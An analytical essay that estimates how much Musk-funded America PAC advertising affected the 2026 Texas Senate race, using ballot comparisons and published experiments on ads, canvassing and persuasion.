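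Political Wire's *Pro-Talarico PAC Pulls Back Curtain On Key Ad* (2026) quotes a Politico report on the leading super PAC backing Talarico, which ran one immigration ad for 244 straight days. The ad used a speech he gave at a rally against ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. According to the group's own data, the ad helped him in South Texas during the primary, but a super PAC has reason to overstate the effect of its ads. Talarico later won Hidalgo County, on the border, by 46.5 points.

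Other contests on the same ballot help separate the Senate race from the wider Democratic wave.

| Texas contest, November 2026 | Democrat | Republican | Democratic margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Senate | 55.1% | 43.0% | 12.1 points |
| Attorney general | 52.4% | 45.9% | 6.4 points |
| Lieutenant governor | 51.7% | 45.6% | 6.1 points |
| US House, all 38 districts | 52.6% | 46.9% | 5.7 points |

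Roughly half of Talarico's margin was common to Democrats across the ballot, and the rest was specific to his race. Mayes Middleton, the Republican who ran to succeed Paxton as attorney general, got about 253,000 more votes than Paxton did.

Paxton's record is an obvious explanation for the gap. *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough* (Cobler, 2026) cites years of legal and ethical controversies and warnings from Republican leaders that nominating him could endanger the seat. Talarico's huge fundraising and his appeal as a candidate could also explain some of the gap. If the attacks on Talarico had persuaded many voters, he would probably have run behind other Democrats, but he ran well ahead of them. The attacks could still have had a small effect, such as reducing his winning margin from 13 points to 12.

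This comparison can't show whether America PAC increased turnout. A Republican who voted because of the PAC would probably have voted for Middleton as well as the Senate nominee, so the added turnout would raise both candidates' totals and leave the gap between them unchanged.

Mesa lists six Senate seats outside Texas that Democrats had flipped by the morning after the election, including those in Ohio and Iowa, where America PAC had run similar ads on transgender issues against Sherrod Brown and Josh Turek. Talarico, Brown and Turek all won, but they did so in the same national Democratic wave, so their wins are closer to one piece of evidence against the ads than to three.

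Researchers sometimes estimate the effect of political ads by comparing neighboring counties on opposite sides of a television market boundary, where similar people see different amounts of advertising. *Political Advertising and Election Results* (Spenkuch and Toniatti, 2018) used this method and found that advertising had almost no effect on total turnout but did change which party's supporters voted. A one-standard-deviation increase in one side's advertising advantage widened its lead in vote share by about half a percentage point. The method requires ads that stop at a geographic boundary, which America PAC's online and streaming ads may not have done.

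### Experiments on digital ads and turnout

The closest test of a campaign like America PAC's was an $8.9 million effort against Trump in 2020, which Aggarwal, Allen, Coppock and colleagues (2023) studied in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising affects voter turnout*. The campaign randomly divided about two million voters in five battleground states into a treatment group, which was shown social media ads for eight months, and a control group, which was not. The researchers then used public voting records to see who had voted.

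The ads had no detectable effect on overall turnout. They seem to have raised turnout by 0.4 percentage points (standard error 0.2) among people who leaned toward Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points (standard error 0.3) among people who leaned toward Trump, though the true effect on the Trump group could easily be zero. The difference between the two groups was barely statistically significant (p = 0.036).

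America PAC's ads could have had a larger effect than the 2020 campaign because midterm turnout is lower, which leaves more people for an ad to bring out, and because the PAC pursued its own side's supporters, whereas the 2020 campaign targeted persuadable voters with little political information. But the PAC's digital ads ran for two months instead of eight, in a state already saturated with political advertising, which could have made their effect smaller.

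For *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues removed political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen users for the last six weeks of the campaign. The study included about 37,000 people on Facebook and 26,000 on Instagram. It found no detectable effect on turnout, opinions of the candidates or political knowledge, either overall or among Democrats and Republicans separately. Because the experiment removed every campaign's ads, the effects of opposing ads may have canceled each other out. It also had too few participants to rule out an effect as small as 0.4 points.

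*The Conditional Effects of Microtargeted Facebook Advertisements on Voter Turnout* (Haenschen, 2023) reports an experiment in Texas during the 2018 midterms. Ads on several political issues did not raise turnout overall, but ads about abortion rights and women's health care raised it by about 1.7 percentage points among women in competitive congressional districts. America PAC was hoping for this kind of result, in which an emotive issue brings out a group that cares about it. However, this was one positive finding among several comparisons, so it may have appeared by chance.

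Canvassing has a better record. In *Field Experiments and the Study of Voter Turnout*, Green, McGrath and Aronow (2013) pooled dozens of experiments and found that canvassing raised turnout by an average of about 2.5 percentage points among the people reached. Many of those experiments took place in lower-profile elections, often with canvassers from local or nonpartisan groups, so paid canvassers in the most expensive Senate race on record might well have had a smaller effect.

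### Experiments on persuasion

Some people who saw America PAC's videos would have voted anyway, and for them the question is whether the ads changed their choice. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people, reported in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver*. Each week they randomly assigned participants to watch campaign ads or an unrelated commercial, then asked them about the candidates.

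On average, an ad moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, though the effect on vote choice was too small to distinguish confidently from zero. Attack ads worked about as well as positive ones, and it made little difference whether a candidate or an outside group sponsored the ad.

Ads tend to have more effect, however, when voters know less about a candidate. Presidential candidates are unusually well known, while Talarico was a state legislator whom many Texans first heard of in 2026. By September he had spent heavily on introducing himself, which probably made his opponents' ads less effective.

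Persuasion also fades. Gerber, Gimpel, Green and Shaw showed this in Texas in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011). Governor Rick Perry's 2006 campaign let them randomly assign when and how heavily about $2 million of advertising ran in different media markets. The ads moved voters strongly toward Perry, but most of the effect disappeared within a week or two. If America PAC's videos worked the same way, anyone they persuaded in September would have needed to see them again in late October.

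### Do ads on transgender issues work better?

No published experiment seems to have tested America PAC's Texas videos. The best-known tests of the theme concern Trump's 2024 "Kamala is for they/them" ad, and they disagree:

- Future Forward, the main super PAC supporting Harris, found that the ad moved viewers 2.7 points toward Trump, according to The New York Times.
- Ground Media, a communications firm that works with LGBTQ advocacy groups, found no statistically significant effect on vote choice, though the ad made viewers less accepting of transgender people.

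Future Forward had no obvious reason to exaggerate the strength of an attack on its own candidate, which makes its figure somewhat more believable. Ground Media found no significant effect, which is the result its partners would have wanted, but the ad could still have had a small one. Neither organization published its work as peer-reviewed research, and both measured opinion soon after people watched the ad.

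Trump's ad used video of Harris talking about surgery for prisoners, while America PAC's narrator made claims about Talarico's votes. Trump's ad also ended with the claim that he was "for you", which linked the issue to the idea that Harris had neglected ordinary people's concerns. America PAC's quoted scripts made no such link. Talarico had also publicly said he opposed surgery for minors, which gave doubtful voters a reason to discount the attack.

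In Virginia's 2025 election for governor, the Republican candidate, Winsome Earle-Sears, also relied heavily on ads about transgender issues and lost by about 15 points. Her race has the same weakness as Paxton's as evidence of the ads' effect, because Democrats did well nearly everywhere that year.

### A rough estimate of the votes gained

If America PAC targeted two million Texans, its $9.4 million in spending came to $4.70 per person, close to the roughly $4.45 per person in the 2020 experiment. Two million is a reasonable guess because the PAC wanted to reach Trump voters who miss midterms, and Trump received about 2.1 million more votes in Texas in 2024 than Paxton did in 2022.

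Applying that experiment's 0.4-point effect gives:

2,000,000 × 0.004 = 8,000 additional votes

Even if all of them went to Paxton, they would equal 0.7% of Talarico's margin. To close the gap through turnout alone, the ads would have had to bring out 1,196,376 more Paxton voters, or 60% of the people on the list.

Other published effects give larger figures:

| Assumption | Change in the margin | Share of Talarico's 1,196,376-vote lead |
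|---|---|---|
| Digital ads raise turnout by 0.4 points among 2 million people | 8,000 | 0.7% |
| The same, at the top of the 95% range (0.8 points) | 16,000 | 1.3% |
| Canvassers reach 500,000 people and raise turnout by 2.5 points | 12,500 | 1.0% |
| Ads persuade 0.7% of 4 million voters to switch from Talarico to Paxton | 56,000 | 4.7% |
| Ads move the margin by 2.7 points among 4 million voters | 108,000 | 9.0% |

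A voter who switches sides counts twice in the fourth row, because Talarico loses a vote and Paxton gains one. The last two rows are far more generous to the ads than the others, because they are based on the assumptions that the ads reached about four in ten of the people who voted, that nobody forgot them before Election Day and that no opposing ads reduced their effect. The second, third and fifth rows add up to 136,500 votes, or about 11% of the margin.

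The ads probably would not have changed the result even if the polls had been right. A lead of 3.3 points among 9.9 million voters is about 326,000 votes, more than twice that combined total.

These calculations cover only America PAC. Texas PAC spent at least ten times as much. A similar estimate for all of Musk's money in Texas would be larger and even less certain, because the hundredth ad a person sees presumably has less effect than the first.

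### Was the money wasted?

Much of the press judged Musk's midterm spending a failure. An Associated Press story carried by PBS News, *Elon Musk gambled $445 million to boost Republicans in the midterms* (2026), called his result the midterm's "worst return on investment", and the headline of Mesa's article said he had "wasted" nearly half a billion dollars. Musk joked on X that his "election-interfering space lasers" must not have worked this time. The press judgments cover all his giving, most of which went to groups other than America PAC.

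If the ads were meant to win the Texas seat, they failed, because Paxton lost by 12.1 points. The result doesn't rule out that he would have lost by more without them, but the experiments suggest the difference would have been small. With 8,000 fewer votes he would have lost by 12.2 points, and with 108,000 fewer by about 13.2. Paxton gained nothing from a narrower defeat, although extra Republican turnout could have helped candidates in closer races on the same ballot.

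Barrett (2026), in *Elon Musk's record $474 million election bet backfires in Texas*, describes the spending as having backfired. Taken literally, this would mean that it cost Paxton votes, perhaps by making Musk himself an issue. Democrats said in September that they would try to make Musk a lightning rod. But Mesa reports that Talarico's campaign did not set out to run against him, and that many voters still admired Musk as an entrepreneur. A backlash is possible, but the evidence for it is no better than the evidence that the ads helped.

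The 12-point margin also makes the decision to spend look worse than it did at the time. The Cook Political Report, a nonpartisan forecaster, still rated the race a tossup the day before the election, and control of the Senate seemed to depend on a handful of states. A donor who cared about the majority had good reason to spend in Texas. A better criticism is that, at 8,000 votes for $9.4 million, America PAC would have paid nearly $1,200 per vote in a state where changing the outcome of even a close race would probably have taken hundreds of thousands of votes.
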